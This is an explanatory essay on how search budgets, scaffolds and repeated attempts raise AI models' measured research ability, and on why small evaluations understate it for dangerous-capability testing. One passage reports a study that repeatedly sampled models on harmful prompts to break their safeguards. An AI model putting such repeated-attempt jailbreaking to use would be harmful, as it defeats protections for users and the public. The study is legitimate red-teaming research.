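# What search-heavy AI research systems show about research ability that standard evaluations miss

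## Demonstrated ability, latent ability and what a search budget adds

Search-heavy AI research systems are programs that run a language model in a loop. The model proposes a solution to a research problem, usually as computer code. An automatic check scores the solution, and the program prompts the model for another, often after showing it the best ones so far. These systems can make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this method to improve algorithms by rewriting them. Sakana AI's AI Scientist applied a related kind of search to whole machine-learning papers. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cited AlphaEvolve as an example of researchers using AI to optimise algorithms, and described AI systems as complementing human researchers rather than replacing them.

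Ordinary tests give the same models far fewer attempts. A model that fails a research task in a handful of tries may solve it in a thousand, if there is a way to score the tries. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model of that year, a set of real software issues to fix. With one attempt per issue, the model fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt worked for 56%, compared with 43% for the best system of the time in a single attempt. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, saw a similar effect on RE-Bench, its set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR staff expected scores to level off quickly as the number of attempts grew, but the scores kept rising.

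The models stayed the same and only the number of attempts changed, so it makes little sense to ask which score reflects a model's "real" ability without considering the resources it had.

### Terms

*Demonstrated ability* is what a model achieved in a particular test, with that test's tools, prompts and budget. *Latent ability* is what the same model could achieve with better tools, better prompts or a larger budget, but the same weights (the numbers learned in training). The gap between the two on a given task is the *headroom*.

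*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, more attempts or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a slightly awkward fit because it is further training and changes the model's weights. Evaluators use it to bring out an ability they suspect the model already has, but it can also teach a new one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

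A *scaffold* is the program around a model that feeds it context, runs its code and determines what it does next. A *scorer* is the automatic procedure that checks a candidate solution and gives it a number. The *search budget* is everything used on one problem, including scoring, measured in attempts, tokens, money or compute. The simplest way to use it is *best-of-k*, which means making k attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one.

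The term "latent ability" is meaningless without a stated budget because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some non-zero probability will eventually produce every correct answer if it is sampled without limit. The size of the budget is a matter of judgement, and there are several proposals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties elicitation to the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. The METR post proposes letting a model use tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than a person would for the same task.

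*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring a minimum success rate to distinguish stable capability from lucky guesses. This makes sense for tasks that a model must get right every day, but it fits research less well, because a faster algorithm needs to be found only once, and anyone can then copy it. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts might still be a useful part of a discovery system, even though it would be too unreliable for work such as accounting.

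This matters for safety because of *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model has an ability that a developer's safety policy treats as a trigger for stronger safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators identify the critical abilities and set a threshold at which each becomes dangerous. The results feed into safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that safety cases often rely on the premise that a model which does not show an ability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. Developers test for the ability to automate AI research, among others, because a model that has it could speed up the development of its successors. Barnett and Thiergart warn that capabilities might then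 grow faster than human evaluators can follow, and that people might no longer understand the research at all. These evaluations test only ability, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that completing a task in a test is little evidence about when a system would attempt it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

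1 − (1 − p)^k

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for the pass@k measure.

If p = 0.002, or one success in 500 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is about 2% in ten attempts, 18% in a hundred and 86% in a thousand. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at such a problem will almost always record a failure, even though a team with a budget of a thousand attempts will usually make a discovery.

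An evaluator can also use the formula to work out how high p could still be after ten failures in a row. The convention is to rule out any value of p that would make that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26, so at 95% confidence, ten straight failures are still compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four.

For longer runs of failures, the upper limit on p is about 3/n after n failures and no successes. A hundred failures are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as 3%, and ruling out the example's rate of 0.002 takes about 1,500 failures in a row. To show that a thousand-attempt search would probably fail, say with less than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator has to show that p is below roughly 0.0001, which takes about 28,000 straight failures. Showing by repetition that a search would fail therefore takes far more attempts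 than running the search.

Most tests report an average over many problems, which can hide how much a larger budget would help. Suppose a model scores 1% on each of two test suites with one attempt per problem. In the first suite, it has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so a thousand attempts per problem would solve practically all of them. In the second, it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, so a thousand attempts would leave the score at 1%.

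Real suites lie in between. Schaeffer and colleagues tested small language models on 128 mathematics problems and tried to break the safeguards of larger models with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem, the chance that all k attempts failed shrank exponentially with k, as the formula implies. The average success rate across problems improved much more slowly, along a power law, because a suite contains some problems with tiny values of p that are first solved long after the easy ones. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls in proportion to k^(−b).

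With N samples per problem, evaluators can't measure a success rate between zero and 1/N, but they do know how many problems fall in that range. Schaeffer and colleagues used this count to fit a curve for the whole suite. On synthetic data with known answers, their method recovered the exponent b with about a tenth of the usual error. The method predicts how the suite's average will grow. It doesn't predict which unsolved problems will be solved, so it can't show whether a single open research problem will be among them.

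### What the formula assumes

The formula requires independent attempts, a fixed p above zero, and a scorer that recognises a success. Fresh samples from the same prompt are independent enough, but the other conditions can fail badly.

Brown and colleagues gave models from several families 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming competition problems. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, another family of small open models, solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw less code in training. When every attempt fails, we can't tell whether p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero or just very small. If p is zero, more attempts won't help, and if it is very small, success may take more attempts than anyone can run.

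The scorer matters just as much. Brown and colleagues separate *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from *precision*, how often one can identify the correct attempt among them. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had a coverage of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried choosing a final answer without knowing which samples were correct, using either a majority vote or a second model that rates answers. Over the same increase in samples, the larger improvement from these two methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly, so nearly all of the extra correct answers went unused.

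A proof checker or a good set of software tests removes most of that problem, which helps explain why these systems work on algorithms and code. Many research questions have no comparable check. Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. The mathematics test checked only the final answer, so some of the "correct" answers among 10,000 samples may have been guesses.

### Graded scores and diminishing returns

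Often there is no pass or fail. A *kernel*, the low-level program that carries out one operation such as matrix multiplication on an AI chip, is just faster or slower than another. The relevant measure is then how good the best of k attempts is likely to be.

Suppose that the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected value of the largest of k draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean:

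(0.2069 × ln(ln k) + 0.942)^4

It gives about 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. The table shows these values next to the pass-or-fail example.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.002 | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 18% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 3.9 |

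Going from ten attempts to a hundred raises the expected best result by about one standard deviation. The next 900 attempts add about 0.7, and the 9,000 after those add about 0.6. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple ceiling for the expected best of k attempts, the square root of 2 ln k, which shows how slow the growth must be.

The spread of a model's attempts matters as much as their average. Suppose model A scores 60 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and model B scores 50 with a standard deviation of 10. On a single attempt, A looks clearly better. With ten attempts each, A's best score should be about 68 and B's about 65. With a thousand attempts each, A's best should be about 76 and B's about 82. A small test would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone planning a large search.

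The bell curve is assumed for convenience, and research ideas may not follow it. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves that the expected best of k grows at most logarithmically for a broad class of distributions, and more slowly still for the normal. It can grow faster when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common. If one idea in ten thousand is worth more than all the others together, a long search can gain far more than the table suggests, provided the searcher can tell the excellent proposals from the merely good. The gain can also be smaller than the table suggests when scores have a hard ceiling, as they do for kernels, which cannot run faster than their chip allows.

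### How evolutionary search differs

In best-of-k, every attempt starts from the same point. *Evolutionary search* keeps a pool of programs that scored well, asks the model to rewrite one of them, scores the result and adds it to the pool. Each success changes the starting point of later attempts, so they are no longer independent and the success probability p does not stay fixed.

The effect can be very large. Suppose a solution requires three separate improvements, each of which the model finds in one attempt out of 100. An independent attempt finds all three one time in a million, so a thousand such attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. If the scorer instead rewards each improvement as it appears and the loop keeps it, the search needs about 300 attempts on average, and a thousand are enough more than 99% of the time.

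That example is optimistic because it assumes that the scorer detects partial progress and that no improvement gets in the way of the next. In practice, a program can score well but leave no room for further improvement, and a search that keeps building on it will waste its budget. This is a good reason to keep a varied pool of programs instead of only the best-scoring one. Returns can diminish here too, if there is less to improve in each round of rewriting than in the one before.

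*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt, in which the model could revise its work, with splitting them across several shorter, separate attempts. Splitting the budget helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a code repository. So an evaluator cannot rely on the formula, applied to a success rate from separate attempts, to predict what an evolutionary search would find.

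A model in an evolutionary loop only has to make an existing program slightly better now and then, rather than solve the problem from scratch. That ability is real and useful in research, but it is smaller than the finished discovery might suggest.

### What a discovery is evidence for

Suppose a system makes 5,000 attempts and finds a kernel 20% faster than the best one engineers had written. One could draw a conclusion about the model, about the system (the model with its scaffold, scorer and budget), or about the system together with the people who framed the problem.

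The claim that is easiest to support is about the people and their tools together. If the kernel really is faster, then together they found a faster kernel. But the people did much of the work. They chose a problem with room for improvement, turned it into something a scorer could measure, and decided when to stop. They may also have supplied the starting program.

A claim about the system is broader, because it implies that the same model and scaffold would do comparably well on other problems they were given. One success cannot establish that. A reader would also need to know how many problems the team tried and what happened on the ones it did not report.

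A claim about the model is a claim that its own proposals made the difference. Researchers can test this by replacing the model with a weaker one, or with random edits to the code, while keeping the loop, the scorer and the budget the same. If the weaker substitute finds the same kernel, the result is mostly due to the search. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) usefully records the identity of the system under test, such as its version and whether it has been fine-tuned, separately from its "operational context", which includes its tools and its limits on tokens or queries.

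### Why success sets a lower bound and failure sets no upper one

A model *can* do something if it does it in at least one set-up. A single success is therefore enough to prove the ability, but a failure shows only that one set-up did not work, since there are always others to try.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success shows the minimum a system can do, but a failure doesn't show the maximum, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have elicited an ability fully. In their example from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Most of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than from repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a similar finding from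 METR that, on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions.

A success sets a lower bound on ability only if it is genuine, and a faulty scorer can pass a solution that does not work. The bound also covers only the tasks in the test, and Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. When a model makes a discovery as part of a larger system, the discovery sets a lower bound on what the whole system can do and is weaker evidence about the model alone.

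Ten failures still limit p to about 26% for that task, prompt and scaffold. With a different scaffold, p may be completely different, as it was for GPT-4 Turbo. McFadyen and colleagues describe their simple methods as giving a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. Where extra budget helped little, they attribute this to their set-up and leave open what other scaffolds might do.

It would be just as wrong to conclude from a small test that a model must have hidden abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes more generally that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. The Pythia models failed 10,000 times on each programming problem, most likely because they could not solve them.

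There is less agreement on what evaluators should do with a lower bound. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and leaving a conservative safety margin above it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that elicitation has no clear end point, since some further improvement is always possible. Barnett and Thiergart suggest a partial solution for misuse by outsiders, which is that evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at eliciting a model's abilities. That is already hard when the attacker is a well-funded state. It is harder still for automated AI research, because the developer is the most likely to run the search and has the compute, the scorers and a strong commercial incentive to make many attempts.

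## Controlled comparisons: the same models with larger budgets

Faster kernels lower the cost of training and running AI models, so developers have a reason to search for them. Kernels are also convenient for measuring what a search budget adds, because a computer can time each attempt. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind. METR retested several models on a public test where they had done badly, this time with more money, more attempts and a better scaffold.

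### METR's kernel study

METR used KernelBench, in which a model is given working code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster version with the same outputs. METR dropped 45 of the 250 tasks in the first three levels. Some had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors would make the comparison unreliable. Others had outputs that barely depended on the inputs, so a model could have stored the answer instead of computing it. METR added 14 harder tasks from recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3 and ran everything on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

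The speedup on a task is the running time of the original code divided by that of the best version found. If every attempt is slower than the original, METR counts the original, so a speedup never falls below 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the speedups across tasks. For example, if the code for one of three tasks becomes eight times faster and the other two are unchanged, the score is the cube root of 8 × 1 × 1, or 2x.

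METR's scaffold, KernelAgent, uses a form of evolutionary search that keeps eight attempts running in parallel. When one ends, the program starts a new one from an earlier attempt or the original code, chosen based on speedup. Most models got 300 attempts per problem, but OpenAI's o1 got 40 because it cost eight times as much.

KernelAgent reached an average speedup of 1.81x when METR took the best kernel from any of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). The original KernelBench method reached 1.05x, even with the best kernel from all seven models its creators had tested. METR spent up to $35 per agent, compared with about $1 in the original work, and speedups were still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. The 1.05x speedup was smaller than programmers get from torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in optimiser, so a reader could fairly have concluded that these models were of no use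 to a kernel engineer.

Besides having more attempts, the models in KernelAgent could build on earlier kernels, used prompts that METR had tuned, and had documentation for CUDA and Triton, two languages for programming GPUs. METR attributes most of the gain to the scaffold and the prompts. The study doesn't show what 300 independent attempts with the original prompt would have achieved.

METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels its agents had found on the first three levels. On the 14 new tasks, the fine-tuning closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, though METR warns that the sample was small. The training kernels came from all the agents, including those running stronger models, so GPT-4o may have gained new abilities rather than shown ones it already had.

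The speedups are useful in practice. METR estimates that optimising a task with o3-mini pays for itself once the code has run for 27 hours on an H100. But the starting code was plain PyTorch that no specialist had optimised, each task used one GPU and left out training, and METR had no human results for comparison. METR judged that none of the kernels were as novel or sophisticated as the best open-source work, such as FlashAttention 2, and its agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR estimates that leading labs spend about five engineer-years optimising each model architecture, roughly 100,000 times the resources its agents used. The low-budget test had missed much ordinary optimising ability, but the results with the larger budget provided no evidence that the models could replace the best kernel engineers.

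### More attempts or more feedback

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had already reported experiments that changed fewer things at once. It measured the share of tasks on which a model wrote at least one correct kernel that ran faster than standard PyTorch. On the second level, where each task combines several operations, DeepSeek-V3's share rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with a hundred. The only other change was a higher sampling temperature, which makes repeated samples differ from each other.

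DeepSeek-V3 failed in all 100 attempts to write a correct kernel for each of 34 first-level tasks. These tasks are all variants of convolution, an operation common in image models. If the variants are about equally hard, the model's success rate on them is probably below 0.1% per attempt, since all 3,400 attempts failed.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared using ten model calls to write ten separate kernels for a task with using them to revise one kernel over ten rounds. When revising, the model received its previous kernel. Some runs also provided error messages and test results, and others provided those plus a profile of which steps were slow. The table gives the percentage of tasks with a correct and faster kernel at each of the three levels.

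| How the model used its calls | DeepSeek-V3, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | DeepSeek-R1, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6 / 4 / 8 | 12 / 36 / 2 |
| Ten separate attempts | 11 / 14 / 14 | not tested |
| Ten rounds, seeing the previous kernel | 9 / 7 / 14 | 18 / 44 / 4 |
| Ten rounds, with errors and test results | 13 / 5 / 22 | 41 / 62 / 12 |
| Ten rounds, with a timing profile as well | 19 / 6 / 14 | 43 / 72 / 18 |

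For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, most of the gain came from feedback. On level 1, ten rounds without feedback raised the score from 12% to 18%, while ten rounds with error messages and test results raised it to 41%. DeepSeek-V3 used feedback much less consistently, and on level 2 it did better with ten separate attempts than with any kind of revision. Two evaluators who both allow ten calls could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

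### Time budgets and human experts

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds a human comparison, which KernelBench lacks. It sets seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, including optimising a kernel, running a scaling-law experiment and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. On these problems, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Experts and AI agents had the same starting solution, hardware and way to score their progress. The problems were hard but feasible, with 82% of expert attempts scoring above zero and 24% matching or beating a strong reference solution.

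The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

Most agent solutions scored close to zero, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very successful approach. On the kernel problem, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who had tried it. The models' strength showed only in the best of many attempts. In a few typical runs they would have seemed incapable of this work, and an average over runs would have looked little better.

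As joelbkr recalls, the best-of-k curve on this test never flattened, so the experts' lead at 32 hours doesn't necessarily mean that the agents had run out of ideas. The agents' scores could have kept rising while the experts' rose faster.

A single agent's performance usually levels off as it works for longer, as joelbkr notes. An agent tends to settle on an approach early, and if the approach is poor, it spends the remaining hours polishing it. A fresh run has a new chance to start well. If each run has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the right approach and failed runs never recover, extending a failed run adds nothing, but 20 short runs have a 64% chance of finding the right approach at least once.

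An evaluator can easily turn the short runs into one long run. joelbkr points out that a scaffold could start independent attempts one after another and keep the highest-scoring solution, because agents on RE-Bench can usually see their score as they work. So the plateau of a single run is partly due to the scaffold. This method requires a scorer, though, which many research problems lack.

joelbkr suspects that other published scores are too low for similar reasons, and gives three examples:

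- PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a chosen test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Even a full ten hours would cost far less than the developers' own versions of these models, which are the only human comparison.
- PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Researchers with or studying for PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but had four times as long. That was reasonable in April 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, and joelbkr expects that models from a year later could use much more time.
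- WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that would each take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour. Agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

These are predictions, since the essay includes no reruns of the three tests with larger budgets. joelbkr also says that METR does not yet know on which tasks more tokens stop improving performance.

### Which tasks respond to more tokens

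McFadyen and colleagues tested this directly by running six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. When the context filled up, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level (or the top of the range, where there is one) to the larger one.

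| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

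Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, but the usual budgets were already large and McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled them. HealthBench is better evidence that larger budgets don't help on some tasks, because its score hardly changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points was measured on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two more problems solved, and the spread was nearly as large as the gain.

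Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Across benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but did not always need fewer tokens. A budget that was large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

Feedback mattered here as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 points when it did not. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the improvement, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer in the series was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

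### Open problems at a fixed price

Benchmarks like these use problems with known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 paper by Adamczewski and Bloom, measured what models could do with a fixed budget on problems that nobody had solved. Several AI companies had announced solutions to open problems without saying how many others they had tried or how much the search had cost. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, selected 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for formal proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

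A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

A pricing mistake gave Astra a larger budget than intended. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. With the extra budget, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405. The attempt would have failed under a strict $300 limit, and Adamczewski and Bloom correctly left it out of the score. The conjecture is problem 1 in the catalogue, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. It says that if every subset of a set of n whole numbers has a different sum, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

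Adamczewski and Bloom then ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra could ordinarily solve Problems 74 and 126, so it would have been surprising if any test of this size had missed them. A small evaluation can easily miss the other three, because each took more than $300 to solve and Astra failed at least one attempt at each.

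All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run. Some of that money was spent solving the same problems again, and the attempts followed no fixed protocol, so the figures can't show how success grows with budget, though they suggest that it grows slowly.

Most of the money was spent on attempts that failed. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five at each, and resolved none. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about a single conjecture, because even a 63% success rate would produce them about 5% of the time. The 172 failures together are more informative, because an average success rate above about 1.7% across those attempts would have made them less than 5% likely. That limit slightly understates Astra's ability, because the 56 conjectures exclude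 every one it had resolved.

A model can also fail this test because it has to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model could find the right argument and still spend the rest of its $300 budget without managing to formalise it.

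### Changing the scaffold

In other comparisons, researchers improve the system around the model and often give it a larger budget too. Google built its AI co-mathematician on Gemini 3.1 Pro and added parallel lines of investigation, compulsory rounds of review and mathematical tools. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%, or about nine problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, entered the problems itself, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress.

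Some of the difference between two scores on such a small set is luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 problems and together solved eight. A gain of 14 problems is much larger than this variation. The system also solved three problems that no earlier system had, although it missed two that others had solved. But running several investigations in parallel uses more compute than running one, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra compute from that of the reviews and tools.

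A second kind of system searches for a better scaffold, the program around the model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own program but kept the underlying language model frozen, so the improvement came from the scaffold. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Its changes included better tools for editing files and better handling of long contexts. But the benchmark scores guided the search, so part of the gain may be specific to those benchmarks.

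Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a better scaffold can also cost less. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, which a player has to work out by experiment. Like research, the games require the player to remember the results of earlier experiments, though they are not research tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model in two harnesses, which are scaffolds for running a test. In the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, Astra reached 99.9% for about $19,000.

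Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. On games it solved in both, Astra used about half as many tokens in the second. The low scores in the Standard harness therefore had little to do with a shortage of tokens. Astra used much of its token budget there to rediscover what it had already worked out.

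OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and found an effect in the same direction.

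ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. Comparing models and estimating one model's best performance require different set-ups, and mixing results from the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

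### How soon newer models caught up

The advantage from search and scaffolding has often been short-lived. In METR's kernel study, kernels from o3-mini alone reached a 1.81x speedup, the same as the best kernels from three older models combined. Both results used KernelAgent, so o3-mini also had the benefit of search, but METR notes that it came out only about three months after the models it matched.

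In mathematics, ordinary runs caught up with a specialised system, the AI co-mathematician, within months. The co-mathematician had set a record of 48% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in May 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's standard scaffold, and about 75% for GPT-5.5. The newer scores come from a corrected version of the problem set, so the size of the gap means little, but the correction's effect would have to be very large to reverse the ranking.

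FrontierMath also provides a case where repeated attempts had nearly stopped helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concludes from 32 runs of GPT-5 that another hundred attempts would yield few new solutions. Epoch AI then pooled these with dozens of runs of other models and estimated that the share of problems solved at least once would probably level off below 70%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the first three tiers in an ordinary evaluation. Errors in the original problems may explain part of the earlier limit, since more attempts don't help when the reference answer is wrong. The rest of the difference suggests that a better model can solve problems that earlier models could not solve in practice, however many attempts they made.

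Progress on the Erdős problems has also been quick. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, less than two months after the benchmark appeared, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. At least 12 of the 17 were conjectures that Astra had failed to resolve in Epoch AI's original attempts.

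## AlphaEvolve's algorithms, mathematical constructions and kernels

The models that attempted the Erdős conjectures in 2026 were among the strongest of their time. More than a year earlier, Google DeepMind had run AlphaEvolve with two much weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system found a new algorithm for multiplying small matrices, better solutions to about ten open mathematical problems, and faster code that Google uses to train Gemini.

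Google did not report what the same models could do on these problems in a handful of attempts, so these are not controlled comparisons. But the standard is higher than on most benchmarks, because a result only counts as a discovery if it beats the best that specialists have published or, in the engineering cases, the code Google was already using.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A person first supplies a starting program and a scorer, and marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. The program has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that returns a constant. The scorer is usually a Python function that runs the program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, the scorer runs the program to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

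AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its pool, along with some other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. Users can add background such as equations or research papers.
3. One of the Gemini models proposes an edit to the parent, usually as passages of code to find and the text to replace them with.
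4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the scorer on the new program, the child.
5. It stores the child in the pool with its scores.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so it keeps up the number of proposals. Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower and occasionally contributes a better idea.

AlphaEvolve uses ideas from two older evolutionary computing methods to keep its pool of programs varied. One, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by their characteristics and keeps the best of each type, so an unusual program can stay in the pool without being the best overall. The other divides the pool into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, which keeps one early success from taking over the whole pool. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the measure they cared about. They suspect this happens because programs that do well on different measures are built differently,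 and showing the model more variety leads to more varied proposals.

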